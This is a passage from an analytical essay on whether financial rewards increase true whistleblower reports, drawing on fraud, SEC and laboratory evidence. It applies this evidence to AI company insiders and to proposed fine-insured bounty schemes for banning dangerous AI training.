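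Even a small increase in true reports could be worth a lot. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, Leder-Luis studied several successful whistleblower suits over Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older and disabled people. He estimates that $1.9 billion in settlements saved the programme nearly $19 billion by deterring further overbilling. In one case, about fraudulent spine surgery, patients' health also improved modestly. According to whistleblower.law's *New Economic Study*, a summary for potential clients, Leder-Luis puts the government's spending on all healthcare whistleblower suits in fiscal 2018 at no more than $108.5 million, and his savings estimate excludes any effect on competitors who saw the penalties. But he chose suits that had succeeded, and his estimate doesn't depend on whether the whistleblowers would have come forward unpaid.

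Deterrence also makes totals hard to interpret. A reward that works well may eventually bring in fewer true reports, because there is less wrongdoing to report. Heemin Lee of Baruch College studied companies subject to state versions of the False Claims Act that let private citizens sue for a share of the money recovered. She concluded that such laws can help deter fraud, according to Chicago Booth's *Do Corporate Whistle-Blower Laws Actually Deter Fraud?* *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* (Luskin, 2025) reports that whistleblowers accounted for about 70% of US civil fraud recoveries between 1987 and 2023, or nearly $53 billion. Deterrence limits what this total can show about the effect of rewards. The figure is strong evidence that the government relies on whistleblowers, but some of them would have reported without a reward.

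### When money puts people off

Payment might also make some people less willing to report. Underhill, in *Money That Costs Too Much*, describes "motivational crowding-out" as a process in which paying for good behaviour undermines social motives such as professionalism or civic duty. In the earlier formula, this is a fall in m, the value of doing the right thing. If a reward reduces m by an amount d, it helps only when

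p·a·S > d

An insider who hates the idea of looking like a bounty hunter may hate it about as much for a $300,000 reward as for a $30 million one. If so, d is roughly fixed, and small rewards are the most likely to backfire. At a 30% share, the $30,000 expected from California's maximum penalty would make reporting less attractive to anyone who would give up more than that to avoid looking greedy. Few people are likely to give up the $18 million expected from the European maximum for that reason.

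*The Incentives Matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) is the most direct comparison of money with other legal tools. Feldman and Lobel ran a series of experimental surveys on a representative panel of more than 2,000 employees, testing monetary rewards, protection from retaliation, a duty to report, and legal liability. In some cases, offering money led to less reporting. The best tool depends on how the legal incentive interacts with the employee's own motives. Results also differed between men and women and with how an incentive was framed.

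The panel's size and breadth are strengths, but the respondents were predicting behaviour in an imaginary situation, where they lost nothing by acting with integrity. Feldman and Lobel report a "holier-than-thou effect", the tendency to think one's own motives purer than other people's. People who think this way will probably understate how much money would influence them.

Unlike a reward, a duty to report can add a penalty for silence. It may also raise m, because an employee who was obliged to report is harder to accuse of disloyalty or greed. A duty should therefore do about as well as money when the employee already thinks the conduct is wrong and the reward is small or unlikely to be paid. It should do worse when reporting could cost the employee millions and nobody could prove that the employee had known.

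The limited laboratory evidence is consistent with this. *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (Wallmeier, 2023) describes an experiment by Schmolke and Utikal in which rewards, commands to report and fines for staying silent each made reporting more likely. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's paper as their basis for saying that the evidence on crowding out is conflicting. They call it a literature review, but it is a laboratory experiment on whistleblower protection that begins with a short summary of earlier work.

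Two studies in that summary found conflicting evidence on crowding out. *Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2020) reports an experiment that varied the payment and whether the public could judge the whistleblower. Payment made people more willing to report without substantially weakening their other motives. In a field experiment, Fiorin offered education staff incentives to report colleagues' absences. They became less willing to report when they would be paid and the absent colleague would face consequences. Fiorin's result deserves some weight because it comes from a real workplace, although informing on a colleague who skips work is very different from exposing a company that endangers the public.

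An experiment by Berger, Perreault and Wainberg suggests another way a reward could do harm. They gave 166 graduate accounting students fraud scenarios and asked how likely somebody was to report. According to ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018), the students thought reporting more likely when the whistleblower would receive a reward. The researchers also looked at reward schemes with a minimum threshold, such as the SEC's $1 million. In a press release from Florida Atlantic University, they warn that when the risks of reporting seem greater than the possible reward, people who know about the reward scheme will be much less likely to report than if they had never heard of it. An insider who knew of a single violation in California would be in this position if the state copied the SEC's threshold. The participants were students making predictions about hypothetical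 people, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

Crowding out is probably real but too weak to cancel the effect of a large reward that people have a fair chance of receiving. The evidence for it comes from surveys, from students and from one experiment on informing against colleagues. The False Claims Act studies, which concern people who took real risks for potentially large sums, suggest that rewards increase reporting.

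Experiments on protecting whistleblowers, rather than rewarding them, have had mixed results. In Wallmeier's own experiment, a manager could embezzle money at a third party's expense and an employee could report it. The two then played a game in which the manager could trust the employee with money or take some of the employee's. Some employees received a guarantee against losing money, some could report anonymously, and some had both protections. Protection increased honest reports and reduced embezzlement, but also led to some false reports. When employees had both protections, managers became less willing to cooperate with them. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, likewise found that protection led to more reports of misbehaviour, but not to the improvements in detection and deterrence that their theory predicted. False claims explained only part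 of the shortfall.

### What whistleblowers' motives can and can't prove

Whistleblowers rarely say they reported fraud for the money. Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello (2010), in *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies*, studied 26 people who had exposed fraud by drug companies. Their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though they had all sued under a law that could pay them. Nearly all the insiders first tried to fix the problem inside the company, and only a few had set out to file a lawsuit. Half of the 26 reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks or insomnia.

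Bankhead (2010), reporting on the study for MedPage Today, lists the limitations the researchers acknowledged. The study included only cases that the Justice Department had joined and that had recovered money. Participants may have given flattering answers or remembered events inaccurately.

Even if all 26 were sincere, the reward could still have mattered a great deal. A person may first complain out of conscience, be ignored, and then have to decide whether to spend years on a lawsuit. In Dey and colleagues' data, successful whistleblowers waited an average of four years after filing to receive their money. The prospect of payment may do little to prompt the internal complaint but a lot to keep the case going. Dey and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for their results, that bigger incentives led more people to go from complaint to lawsuit.

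The 30 famous cases that Beri and Baker collected show the same mix of motives. Nearly all of the whistleblowers seemed to have a moral motive, 27% had a financial one, and at least 33% had a grudge. As few as 7% may have acted on moral grounds alone. The share with a financial motive is fairly high, given how few could have claimed an official reward.

None of this can establish whether rewards cause reporting, because everyone in the sample reported. Suppose 1,000 insiders know about something dangerous and 30 of them speak up, 26 for moral reasons. A reward might have persuaded another 60, or it might have deterred ten of the 26. A study of the original 30 would look the same either way. To tell the difference, researchers need to know about the other 970 or compare groups that faced different rewards, as Dey and colleagues did. Beri and Baker acknowledge the problem and tried to reduce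 it by recording what they could about colleagues who kept quiet, but the information was too sparse to publish.

Choosing famous cases makes the bias worse. Only 13% of the 30 sought anonymity, whereas the SEC does not reveal whom it pays, so a list of famous names leaves out many of the people a reward persuaded. The sample is more useful for identifying obstacles to reporting. At least 40% of these people doubted that anyone would act on their report, yet reported anyway. An agency known to investigate properly would raise p in the formula, and might persuade people whom neither conscience nor a percentage of the fine has moved.

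### From fraud to AI

Some of this should apply to AI companies. Dyck and colleagues found that employees have an advantage because they come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, while outsiders have to search for it. A researcher who runs a safety test has the same advantage. There is also no obvious reason why a large reward that motivates hospital staff wouldn't motivate AI staff.

But AI employees would need much larger rewards. Dey and colleagues estimate that whistleblowing reduced people's annual income by about $6,500 in the long run, while the average whistleblower could expect about $140,000 in rewards, enough to cover more than 20 years of lost income. An AI employee with the expected loss of $1.2 million used earlier would need more than eight times as much to break even. Dey and colleagues also doubt that existing rewards are big enough to tempt senior managers, who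 filed only about 4% of the employee suits. Many AI researchers are paid more like those managers than like the rank-and-file staff who filed most of the suits.

Public opinion may also discourage AI insiders from reporting. In the *Motivating Whistleblowers* experiment, the prospect of public judgment discouraged reporting when the public was unaware of the harm and encouraged it when the public was aware. Butler and colleagues recommend paying corporate whistleblowers in general, and also shielding them from publicity when the harm is hard to see. Danger from an unreleased model is very hard for the public to see, so AI insiders probably need anonymity as well as money.

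The pending federal AI bill protects whistleblowers but offers them no awards because, as Luskin explains, Congress typically offers awards only when it passes standards for a whole industry, which it has not done for AI. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower provisions of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, led employees to expose more fraud. That is a discouraging precedent for the bill, although their data ended only two years after the act passed, and the laboratory studies suggest that protection does increase reporting.

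Environmental damage is probably a closer parallel than fraud, since the victims are often members of the public who don't know they are at risk. In *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards*, Iwasaki argues for a comprehensive reward programme in that field. He contends that concern for others is a crucial motive for both internal and external reports, and that critics exaggerate the risk that rewards will draw employees away from internal channels. But he argues for such a programme without testing one. The parallel is also imperfect, because a polluter has usually broken an environmental law and an AI company may not have broken any law.

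A false claim for government money violates a statute, harms an identifiable victim and involves a measurable sum. Researchers depend on these features as much as prosecutors do. Dey and colleagues could treat a settlement as a rough sign that a report was true, and Leder-Luis could estimate the benefit of a suit from Medicare's later spending. But if a company shelves an AI model because an employee warned that it was dangerous, no later record will show whether the employee was right.

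How far the fraud evidence applies therefore depends on what the insider reports. If an insider reports that executives misdescribed the results of a failed cyberattack test, investigators could check the report against emails and test logs, much as they check invoices in a fraud case. The evidence gives fairly good reason to expect a large reward to bring out more such reports. But a warning that a new design will make future models harder to control is a forecast, and none of these studies measured whether money produces more accurate forecasts.

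Beri and Baker point out that before a system's release, a potential whistleblower may also struggle to tell whether there is reasonable cause to think it high-risk. They suggest that a whistleblower office include an advisory body to help people decide. That help might matter more than a higher reward percentage to an employee who is worried but not certain.

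## Do rewards bring in false or strategic reports?

An employee who is worried but not certain may report and turn out to be wrong. Critics of rewards often group such mistakes with lies, but money could cause five separate problems:

- honest error, if the hope of payment makes people see ordinary conduct as suspicious
- invention
- delay, if an insider waits for the penalty, and so their share of it, to grow
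- bypassing internal channels, where a colleague might have fixed the fault sooner
- reports meant to hurt a rival or settle a grudge

Rewards could bring in false reports, through honest error or invention, and strategic ones, where people delay, bypass internal channels or act on a grudge. Strategic reports may be entirely true. There is some evidence of delay and very little of invention, at least in the American schemes. Most of the evidence is against the worry that rewards lead people to bypass internal channels. Grudges are common among whistleblowers but don't make their reports untrue. Honest error is probably the biggest problem for AI, but nobody seems to have measured it.

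### Why false reports matter for deterrence

A company's financial incentive to comply with a rule is

(P1 − P0)·S

P1 is the chance of a sanction if the company breaks the rule, P0 is the chance if it complies, and S is again the sanction. The expression (P1 − P0)·S is the left side of the earlier condition for obeying the law, (q − f)·S > G, with clearer labels. A company that expects a fine whether or not it complies has no financial reason to comply.

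Suppose S is $600 million, the European maximum used earlier, and rewards raise both probabilities.

| | P1 | P0 | Incentive to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rewards | 0.20 | 0.02 | $108 million |
| Rewards, many false reports succeed | 0.50 | 0.35 | $90 million |
| Rewards, false reports rarely succeed | 0.50 | 0.02 | $288 million |

In the second row, the government catches half of all offenders instead of a fifth, but companies have less incentive to comply. A company that could gain $100 million by skipping a precaution would take it if there were no rewards, but would skip it once they are offered. A careful company would expect to pay $210 million in undeserved fines, up from $12 million.

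These probabilities are invented, and only a very poor enforcement system would punish 35% of innocent companies. Beri and Baker point out that compliance depends on the chance that a false report succeeds, not on how many people send one. A false tip that an analyst dismisses doesn't change P0. It still takes the analyst's time, and an innocent company may pay for lawyers or lose customers if the accusation leaks.

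### When does lying pay?

Buccirossi, Immordino and Spagnolo model the decision to file a false report in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*. A company decides whether to break the law. An employee sees what it did, then files a true claim, files a false one or stays silent. If the court convicts the company, the employee receives a reward R. If the court acquits it, the employee pays a penalty K for lying. Courts make mistakes, so an employee can be penalized for a true claim or rewarded for a false one.

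Let g be the chance that the court convicts a guilty company and i the chance that it convicts an innocent one. Telling the truth about a guilty company pays, on average, if g·R is greater than (1 − g)·K. Lying about an innocent one pays if i·R is greater than (1 − i)·K. A scheme that attracts only true reports therefore needs

i/(1 − i) < K/R < g/(1 − g)

With g at 0.8 and i at 0.1, the penalty must be between one-ninth and four times the reward, or $2 million to $72 million for an $18 million reward. Employees accuse innocent companies if the penalty is lower, while a higher one keeps even honest employees quiet, and every company in the model then breaks the law because nobody else can expose it. Few employees could pay even $2 million, which is why the three economists think large rewards require criminal penalties for fabrication.

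Retaliation discourages both honest employees and liars from reporting. If it is certain and costs the employee L, nobody reports unless the reward R is greater than L. If the court is right more than half the time about guilty companies and about innocent ones, a reward of K + 2L, where K is the penalty, always makes reporting worthwhile for honest employees but not for liars. With a $2 million loss and a $5 million penalty, that reward would be $9 million.

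A judge who distrusts paid witnesses may demand stronger proof. This protects innocent companies but also lets more guilty ones go, so it can discourage honest reports as well as lies. In the model, only greater accuracy both encourages true reports and discourages false ones.

The penalty looks harsh because it also falls on an honest employee whenever a guilty company wins. A fuller version of the model gives the employee a separate trial for lying, which reduces the risk to honest people. But in every version the employee knows for certain whether the company broke the law, so the model covers deliberate lies but not honest mistakes. A footnote quotes the legal scholar Amanda Rose, who thinks fabrication is unlikely under the SEC's rules because people submit tips under penalty of perjury and the SEC pays only after a successful case. She worries instead that a large bounty could lead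 people "to view honest conduct as suspicious". The threat of a perjury charge does little to deter such people, because they believe what they are saying.

FREE Policy Briefs reports only "very few anecdotal cases" of malicious or false reporting in the United States. This suggests that invented reports are rare, but lies that fail may leave no public record. Oxford Law Blogs' *Revisiting Old Arguments Against Whistleblower Awards as UK Reconsiders Their Implementation* (2024) counts five people whom the SEC had disqualified for abusing its programme. The SEC then barred five in fiscal 2025. Neither number is a good measure of lying, because the SEC can bar people who file three or more frivolous award claims, often for cases in which their tips played no part. Someone who invents a fraud and never asks for money wouldn't appear in either count. The risk of false reports is greater where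 no court will test the story, as with Curveball, the Iraqi informant whose invented weapons laboratories helped make the case for war in 2003.

### What tip numbers can and can't show

According to the SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), the agency received about 24,980 tips that year and rewarded 47 people, or one person for every 530 tips. More than 14,000 of the tips came from two people, an average of about 38 a day between them, so the low ratio of rewards to tips doesn't show that nearly all the tips were worthless.

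| Fiscal year | All tips | From the same two people | From everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | about 24,980 | more than 14,000 | about 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

The record total in 2024 therefore did not indicate wider interest. The law firm Carlton Fields concluded from that year's report that the programme was levelling off, but tips from everyone else rose by about a third the following year.

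Even without the two heavy filers, the ratio of rewards to tips doesn't measure how many tips are true. Awards are slow, so most of the 47 people probably sent their tips years earlier, and the $1 million threshold excludes accurate tips about small frauds or ones that led a company to correct itself quietly. The rate of penalties can also be very low where regulators don't pay for tips, as in Britain. Its two main financial regulators, the FCA and PRA, told Parliament in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* (2014) that less than 1% of their whistleblowing cases led to financial penalties. Most led to closer supervision instead.

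A high volume of tips does create a burden, though. Beri and Baker cite complaints that the SEC has only 30 to 50 employees to sift tens of thousands of tips a year. That number is hard to check because the agency's whistleblower office leaves the sifting to a separate Office of Market Intelligence.

How much the volume matters depends on how many reports are true to begin with. If b is the share of reports that describe a real hazard, s the share of those that reviewers correctly flag, and e the share of mistaken or false reports that they flag by accident, then the share of flagged reports that are real is

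b·s / (b·s + (1 − b)·e)

Suppose an AI whistleblower office receives 1,000 reports a year, of which 20 describe a real hazard. Fairly good reviewers might flag 80% of the real hazards and 10% of the other reports. That would be 16 real hazards and 98 false alarms, so only 14% of the flagged cases would be real. If a fifth of the reports described real hazards, about two-thirds of the cases the same reviewers flagged would be real.

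Now suppose that rewards double the true reports to 40 and triple the others to 2,940. The reviewers flag 32 real hazards and 294 false alarms. If the office can fully investigate only 100 cases a year and picks them at random from the flagged ones, it will find about 14 real hazards without rewards and about 10 with them.

A second team of reviewers could reverse this. If they were as accurate as the first team and made different mistakes, they would cut the 326 flagged cases to about 55, of which 26 would be real. The office could investigate all of them. Without rewards, two rounds of review would leave it with only 13 real hazards. So extra staff might make a harmful reward scheme useful, if the office could hire enough people able to judge the reports.

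### Delay, internal channels and grudges

A percentage reward gives people a reason to delay reporting. If a fraud would bring a $10 million sanction today and a $15 million sanction next year, a 30% share would grow from $3 million to $4.5 million. The SEC would have to cut the late reporter's share to 20% to remove the gain from waiting.

It made eight reductions for delay in fiscal 2025, up from three the year before. Oxford Law Blogs describes the reductions as a small fraction of award orders, but the 2025 figure may be as high as one recipient in six. These counts cover only successful whistleblowers and don't distinguish those who waited for a bigger payment from those who waited out of fear. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, where few people could have claimed a reward, at least two-thirds of whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the wrongdoing.

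Competition between insiders also discourages waiting. In one 2024 case, the SEC paid about $82 million to the person whose tip started the investigation and about $16 million to someone who came later. Competition works when several people know the secret and each suspects that another may report it. A researcher who is the only person to understand a test result risks less by waiting. European fines could increase the temptation to wait, because the maximum fine depends on turnover. If an AI company's revenue doubles in a year, so do the largest possible fine and the whistleblower's share of it. A year's delay might also be much more dangerous with an unsafe model than with misleading accounts.

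There is less support for the worry that rewards lead people to bypass internal channels. Oxford Law Blogs reports that about 80% of SEC whistleblowers first complained internally, though this figure probably covers only those who won awards, since the SEC can't know what everyone else did. In the lawsuits Dey and colleagues studied, better rewards didn't make internal complaints less common. Half of the whistleblowers Beri and Baker studied also complained internally first, though at least 83% eventually went to someone outside the organization. The two routes can also work together. In 2024 the SEC paid more than $37 million to someone whose persistent internal complaints had led their employer to investigate and report itself.

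But internal reporting has its own dangers. Buccirossi and his co-authors add an internal channel to their model and assume that top managers are guilty. An employee who complains internally gives the managers a chance to buy the employee's silence with a bribe or a promotion. In some cases the employee can also extract money from an innocent company by threatening a false report. Professional bounty hunters would make this kind of blackmail a larger risk. The economists conclude that a reward scheme shouldn't require people to report internally first. This seems right when executives have approved the dangerous work, but going to a colleague first is usually faster when an engineer has made a mistake that the company would gladly fix.

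Beri and Baker counted grudges in one-third of cases, but the true share could be as high as 63% because the evidence was unclear in another nine. Yet all of these people's reports had succeeded. Somebody who hates their manager may look harder for evidence and be more willing to hand it over. Rivals can report for money too. About 38% of the people the SEC rewarded in fiscal 2024 were outsiders, a group that can include competitors, investors and market analysts. Their information had contributed to successful cases, so any commercial motive had not made it useless.

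Critics of the False Claims Act also feared that a few professional whistleblowers would dominate it. David Engstrom tested this claim using more than 4,000 qui tam suits filed between 1986 and 2011. According to the summary in *Whistleblower Rewards, False Reports, and Corporate Fraud*, he rejected it and found that specialist law firms helped uncover larger frauds.

Employees can have strategic reasons to report even without a reward. In Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider's theory, an unproductive employee who expects to be dismissed files a false claim because whistleblower protection will delay the dismissal. As a possible remedy, they suggest withholding protection until a court has ruled on the claim. Buccirossi and his co-authors object that the theory assumes instant court rulings and no punishment for lying. In practice, an honest employee might go without protection for years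 while waiting for a ruling.

### Britain's case against paying

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) opposed rewards in a 2014 note, written after a parliamentary commission on banking standards had recommended research into American rewards. The regulators had visited several US agencies and lent a member of staff to the SEC. They feared that opportunists would pass on rumours and damage innocent people's reputations, and that some traders might entrap others in a crime to report them. They also argued that defence lawyers could attack a witness who stood to gain from a conviction, and that large payments might undermine the internal reporting systems they wanted banks to build. An earlier commission set up by a whistleblowing charity had raised similar objections, including "false or delayed reporting", according to JD Supra.

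Their main empirical claim was that there was no evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of reports. They also noted that the FCA's recorded whistleblowing cases had risen by 55% from 2011 to 2012 and by another 42% the year after, without any payments.

The economist Giancarlo Spagnolo was furious, his then employee Theo Nyreröd recalls in the acknowledgements to his thesis. Nyreröd complains in *Corporate Wrongdoing and Whistleblower Regimes* that the seven-page note cited no research and contained many inaccurate statements. The two replied with *Myths and Numbers on Whistleblower Rewards*, which argues that even important institutions had made claims about rewards that had no empirical support or openly contradicted the evidence. The paper with Buccirossi and Immordino lists research the regulators had overlooked, including the study by Dyck and colleagues, which had circulated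 since 2007. It also cites a study of how investors reacted to the SEC scheme. Companies that had lobbied against the scheme, especially those with weak compliance programmes, had unusually high share returns around events that brought it closer. Investors are unlikely to have reacted that way if they had expected many false claims.

The critics were right that the regulators had ignored good evidence. But the regulators' conclusion was about financial services, and the strongest result in Dyck and colleagues' study came from healthcare. The regulators said that at most a handful of whistleblowers had been eligible for awards under the new American financial schemes. In 2014 it would have been fair to conclude that nobody yet knew how well rewards worked in finance, which is a weak basis for saying that they wouldn't work. The regulators also described how rewards might lead to malicious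 reports and entrapment, but gave no cases.

Ten years later the SEC had paid 444 people. *Reframing the UK Debate on Financial Crime Whistleblower Rewards*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, says the FCA's case "now seems pretty thin". It quotes a 2021 review of the research, which found that common concerns about reward programmes had not materialised.

British policy has begun to shift. Ropes & Gray's *The FCA's 2024/2025 Annual Report on whistleblowing is out* reports that the Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud and bribery, promised in April 2024 to explore incentives for whistleblowers. Progress on such incentives was a key aim in the office's 2025–26 business plan. The FCA has remained sceptical.

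### Why AI claims are harder to check

The American record is reassuring partly because financial regulators can check an accusation against bank records and a settled definition of fraud. An AI office judging whether a model was dangerous would have neither advantage.

Like a prize fund, the office would struggle to find reviewers who don't work for the accused company or a competitor. Beri and Baker describe the industry as fairly tight-knit, so an independent expert may well have friends on one side of the dispute. An expert could also recognise an anonymous whistleblower from details of an experiment that only a few people worked on.

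The evidence is often secret as well. A reviewer may need the model, the test logs and staff messages about them, all of which the company controls. The company may also have retrained the model since the test. If a reviewer fails to reproduce the alarming behaviour, the employee may have been mistaken, or the company may have fixed or hidden the problem.

Reviewers with full access could still disagree. The OpenAI researchers who objected to less readable reasoning were making a forecast, and an equally honest colleague could have thought the benefits were worth the risk. Paying for such warnings might lead to more honest mistakes, because people would have a financial reason to interpret ambiguous results as alarming.

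Suppose reviewers of these disputed claims uphold 60% of the correct ones and 40% of the mistaken ones. For an $18 million reward, the penalty that deters lies without silencing honest people must then be between $12 million and $27 million in Buccirossi and his co-authors' model, instead of between $2 million and $72 million. Most employees couldn't pay that, and it wouldn't prevent sincere mistakes. Of the 1,000 reports in the earlier example, these reviewers would uphold 12 about real hazards and 392 false alarms, so 97% of the companies they pursued would have done nothing dangerous.

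## Could private bounty hunters police AI research?

A government office that rewarded AI whistleblowers would have to judge every report itself, with too few experts. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, would leave most detective work to for-profit investigators. *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime* (2018), his general proposal for criminal law, would let anyone investigate and prosecute, while legislators would still decide what is illegal and courts would decide who is guilty. The offender would owe a fine, guaranteed by an insurer, and whoever proved the case would earn a bounty. Other people have since suggested using these "fine-insured bounties" to stop dangerous AI research, though nobody has tried it.

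### How a fine-insured bounty works

Under Hanson's rules, everyone must carry insurance that covers at least a few million dollars in legal penalties. Fines replace prison as the official punishment for every crime except being uninsured. Bounty hunters gather evidence at their own expense and collect a set sum if they win a conviction.

The government sets the fine and the bounty separately, and Hanson expects the fine to be much larger. In *Bounty Hunter Blackmail* (2019), he suggests a fine of roughly

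F = H/q + c

H is the social harm of one more offence, q is the chance of catching the offender, and c is the cost of enforcement. If an offence does $20 million of harm, half of all offenders are caught, and enforcement costs $10 million, the fine is $50 million. Competition should push hunters' average costs up to about the size of the bounty, so the bounty here would be around $10 million.

Suppose a law bans a certain kind of training run and sets a $50 million fine and a $10 million bounty. An engineer notices her company doing such a run and copies the logs. She could go to court herself, but she sells the logs to a professional hunter for $2 million. The hunter spends another $5 million on experts and lawyers and convinces a judge. The hunter has to move quickly because, under the proposal in Hanson's *Privatizing Crime Detecting & Enforcing*, only the first hunter to convince the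 court gets paid. The company's insurer pays the fine. The government pays the hunter the bounty, which leaves the hunter a profit of $3 million and the government $40 million for victims and other uses. The company's own penalty depends on its insurance contract, and might be a share of the fine, a higher premium or an inspector in the building.

The government can end a qui tam suit, but Hanson wants many competing bounty hunters so that no official can quietly drop a case, including a case against another official.

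### Insurers as monitors

The insurer is supposed to prevent most offences before a hunter gets involved. Extinction Bounties' *The Hook*, an introductory essay on a website that promotes the scheme, uses littering to explain the incentive. An insurer that charges $10 a year to cover a $1,000 fine loses money if more than 1% of its clients are fined in a year. For the $50 million fine, a 1% yearly risk would cost the insurer $500,000 a year on average. If access to the company's training logs cut the risk to 0.1%, the expected cost would fall to $50,000, so monitoring would save the insurer money as long as it cost less than $450,000 a year.

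Extinction Bounties' *The Forward* predicts that insurers will ask for live monitoring and mandatory logs, and charge more to clients who refuse. It says aviation insurers pressed airlines to improve safety in a similar way. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes insurers that audited clients and paid for safety research, but also insurers that underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged clients to hide information. Insurance can also make clients less careful, because the insurer pays for their mistakes. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could make advanced AI safer, but probably only under a carefully designed mandate. He thinks the mandate should focus on catastrophic risks, encourage a specialised insurer, and bar "pure captives", which are insurers that a company owns to cover itself.

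Even a diligent insurer has little reason to make a hazard public. If a client has already broken the law, the insurer will have to pay the fine once anyone proves it. *The Forward* opens with a story that illustrates this problem, apparently by accident. An insurer buys documents showing shoddy construction at an agricultural start-up. It privately warns a scientist who is about to take a job there, but doesn't go public because it lacks conclusive proof and doesn't want a fight. After the start-up fails, the insurer reportedly sells the evidence to the founder at a large profit.

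### Distrust within teams

A post on the forum LessWrong applied the scheme to AI by imagining that Arkansas imposed a $1,000 fine on anyone who tried to advance AI and gave the money to whoever turned them in. Extinction Bounties' *The Goal* proposes much larger fines for training models more powerful than today's. Unlike Hanson's proposal, both would pay the whole fine to the accuser. Both would also fine each member of a team, so the reward for turning in a team would grow with its size.

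If a team of 50 people is doing banned research and each faces a $100,000 fine, the first to report the others collects $5 million and keeps $4.9 million after paying their own fine. On a team of five, the first to report would keep $400,000.

A large team also contains more people who might talk. If each of n members independently has a chance x of reporting within a year, the chance that the secret survives the year is

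(1 − x)^n

| Team size | What the first to report keeps | Chance of a report if x is 2% | Chance of a report if x is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $400,000 | 10% | 23% |
| 20 | $1.9 million | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | $4.9 million | 64% | 92% |

The true difference between small and large teams could be bigger, because x should rise with the reward. x should also rise when team members suspect each other of planning to report, since anyone who waits while a colleague reports loses $100,000. Extinction Bounties' *The Gist* calls this a many-player prisoner's dilemma and concludes that betrayal quickly becomes nearly certain as a group grows.

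That seems too confident, because teammates don't decide independently. They often share beliefs about their work, and a company can hire for loyalty. The reward also has to outweigh the damage to the informer's career. With the expected loss of $1.2 million used earlier and a 10% chance of a conviction, the expected value of the $4.9 million reward is only $490,000, so money alone would not persuade anyone on the team. The chance of a conviction would have to exceed about 24%. The reward for exposing a team of 13 or fewer would be too small even if a conviction were certain, so companies would have a good reason to split secret work among small groups.

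One of the site's own examples also suggests that secrets can last. Michael Bawduniak received about $266 million under the False Claims Act for exposing payments that the drug company Biogen made to doctors. By the site's account, he spent seven years documenting them. Other employees could have earned a large reward by reporting first, yet the payments evidently went on for years.

Extinction Bounties argues that suspicion among colleagues is useful because secrets are harder to keep when any co-worker, intern or boss could be collecting evidence. But researchers also find hazards by talking to each other and to outside experts, as two of the people OpenAI dismissed had done. If a colleague could sell a worried message as evidence of a crime, fewer people would write one, and a researcher puzzled by a test result would get less help working out whether it was dangerous.

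Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* accepts that huge fines and poorly defined offences could scare people away from useful work, including AI safety research, and argues that careful drafting can prevent this. The drafting would be difficult because safety researchers sometimes train a model to misbehave so they can study it, and a bounty hunter might present that as the offence.

### What happens when offenders report themselves?

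Paying the whole fine to the accuser creates a loophole. Someone working alone can report their own offence, pay $100,000 and receive $100,000. All 50 members of the team could report themselves together, pay $5 million and divide the same $5 million. In a story in *The Gist*, a drug dealer and his two employees do something like this, also turn in their supplier and clients, and end up rich.

Insurance makes the self-reporting loophole worse. *The Hook* describes a hypothetical policy that costs $5 a year and pays 90% of a first littering fine. A litterer with that policy who reported himself would pay $100 of the $1,000 fine, receive the full $1,000 as the accuser, and make $895 after the premium. Insurers would presumably refuse to cover self-reported offences, but that would discourage early confessions.

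Extinction Bounties' *What About Turning Yourself In?* replies that the trick works only once, because afterwards the offender's premiums rise sharply and no company in the industry will hire them, since its own premiums would rise too. This deters people from gaming the scheme, but it also punishes insiders who joined a project in good faith, realised it was dangerous and reported it. It therefore raises L in the earlier formula for the people whose evidence is most useful.

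Hanson's version handles confession better. When an offender confesses quickly, Hanson would pay no bounty and charge a lower fine. A company that owed $15 million after confessing, instead of $50 million after a conviction, would have a reason to confess but would not profit from doing so.

### Blackmail and entrapment

A hunter with proof of an offence can offer to keep quiet in exchange for payment instead of going to court. If the fine is $50 million and the bounty is $10 million, any payment between those amounts leaves both the hunter and the offender better off. *The Catches* gives the hypothetical example, with the same figures, of a lab offering $15 million for silence.

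Hanson thinks deals to buy a hunter's silence are harder than they look. Another hunter may find the same evidence, or buy it from the one who has just been paid. The blackmailer may lack proof and be recording the conversation to get it. A blackmailer could also demand more money later, so the offender would have to spread the payments over time. Hanson still concludes that if the fine is more than about three times the bounty, the law would have to ban these deals and most contact between hunters and insurers.

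That ban has a serious drawback. A hunter who saw an offence coming could no longer sell the insurer a warning, and would do better to wait for the offence and claim the bounty. Waiting does little harm when the offence is littering, but with AI it would mean waiting until the dangerous training run had started.

Giving the accuser the whole fine makes bribes less tempting. According to Extinction Bounties' *Intellectual History of Fine-Insured Bounties*, the economists Gary Becker and George Stigler argued in 1974 that an enforcer who keeps the fine won't accept a smaller bribe. But their argument works less well for insiders, whose careers may suffer if they go public. A member of the 50-person team who expected to lose $1.2 million by reporting would be better off taking a $4 million bribe than collecting $4.9 million. A company that covered its staff's fines would save $1 million by paying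 the bribe and could continue the project.

Hanson is fairly relaxed about blackmail by amateurs who stumble on evidence, a group that would include most insiders, because they spend little on detection and the offender still pays. This view makes sense if the only aim is to make crime expensive, but much less sense for hazardous AI development, because the public learns nothing and the work may continue.

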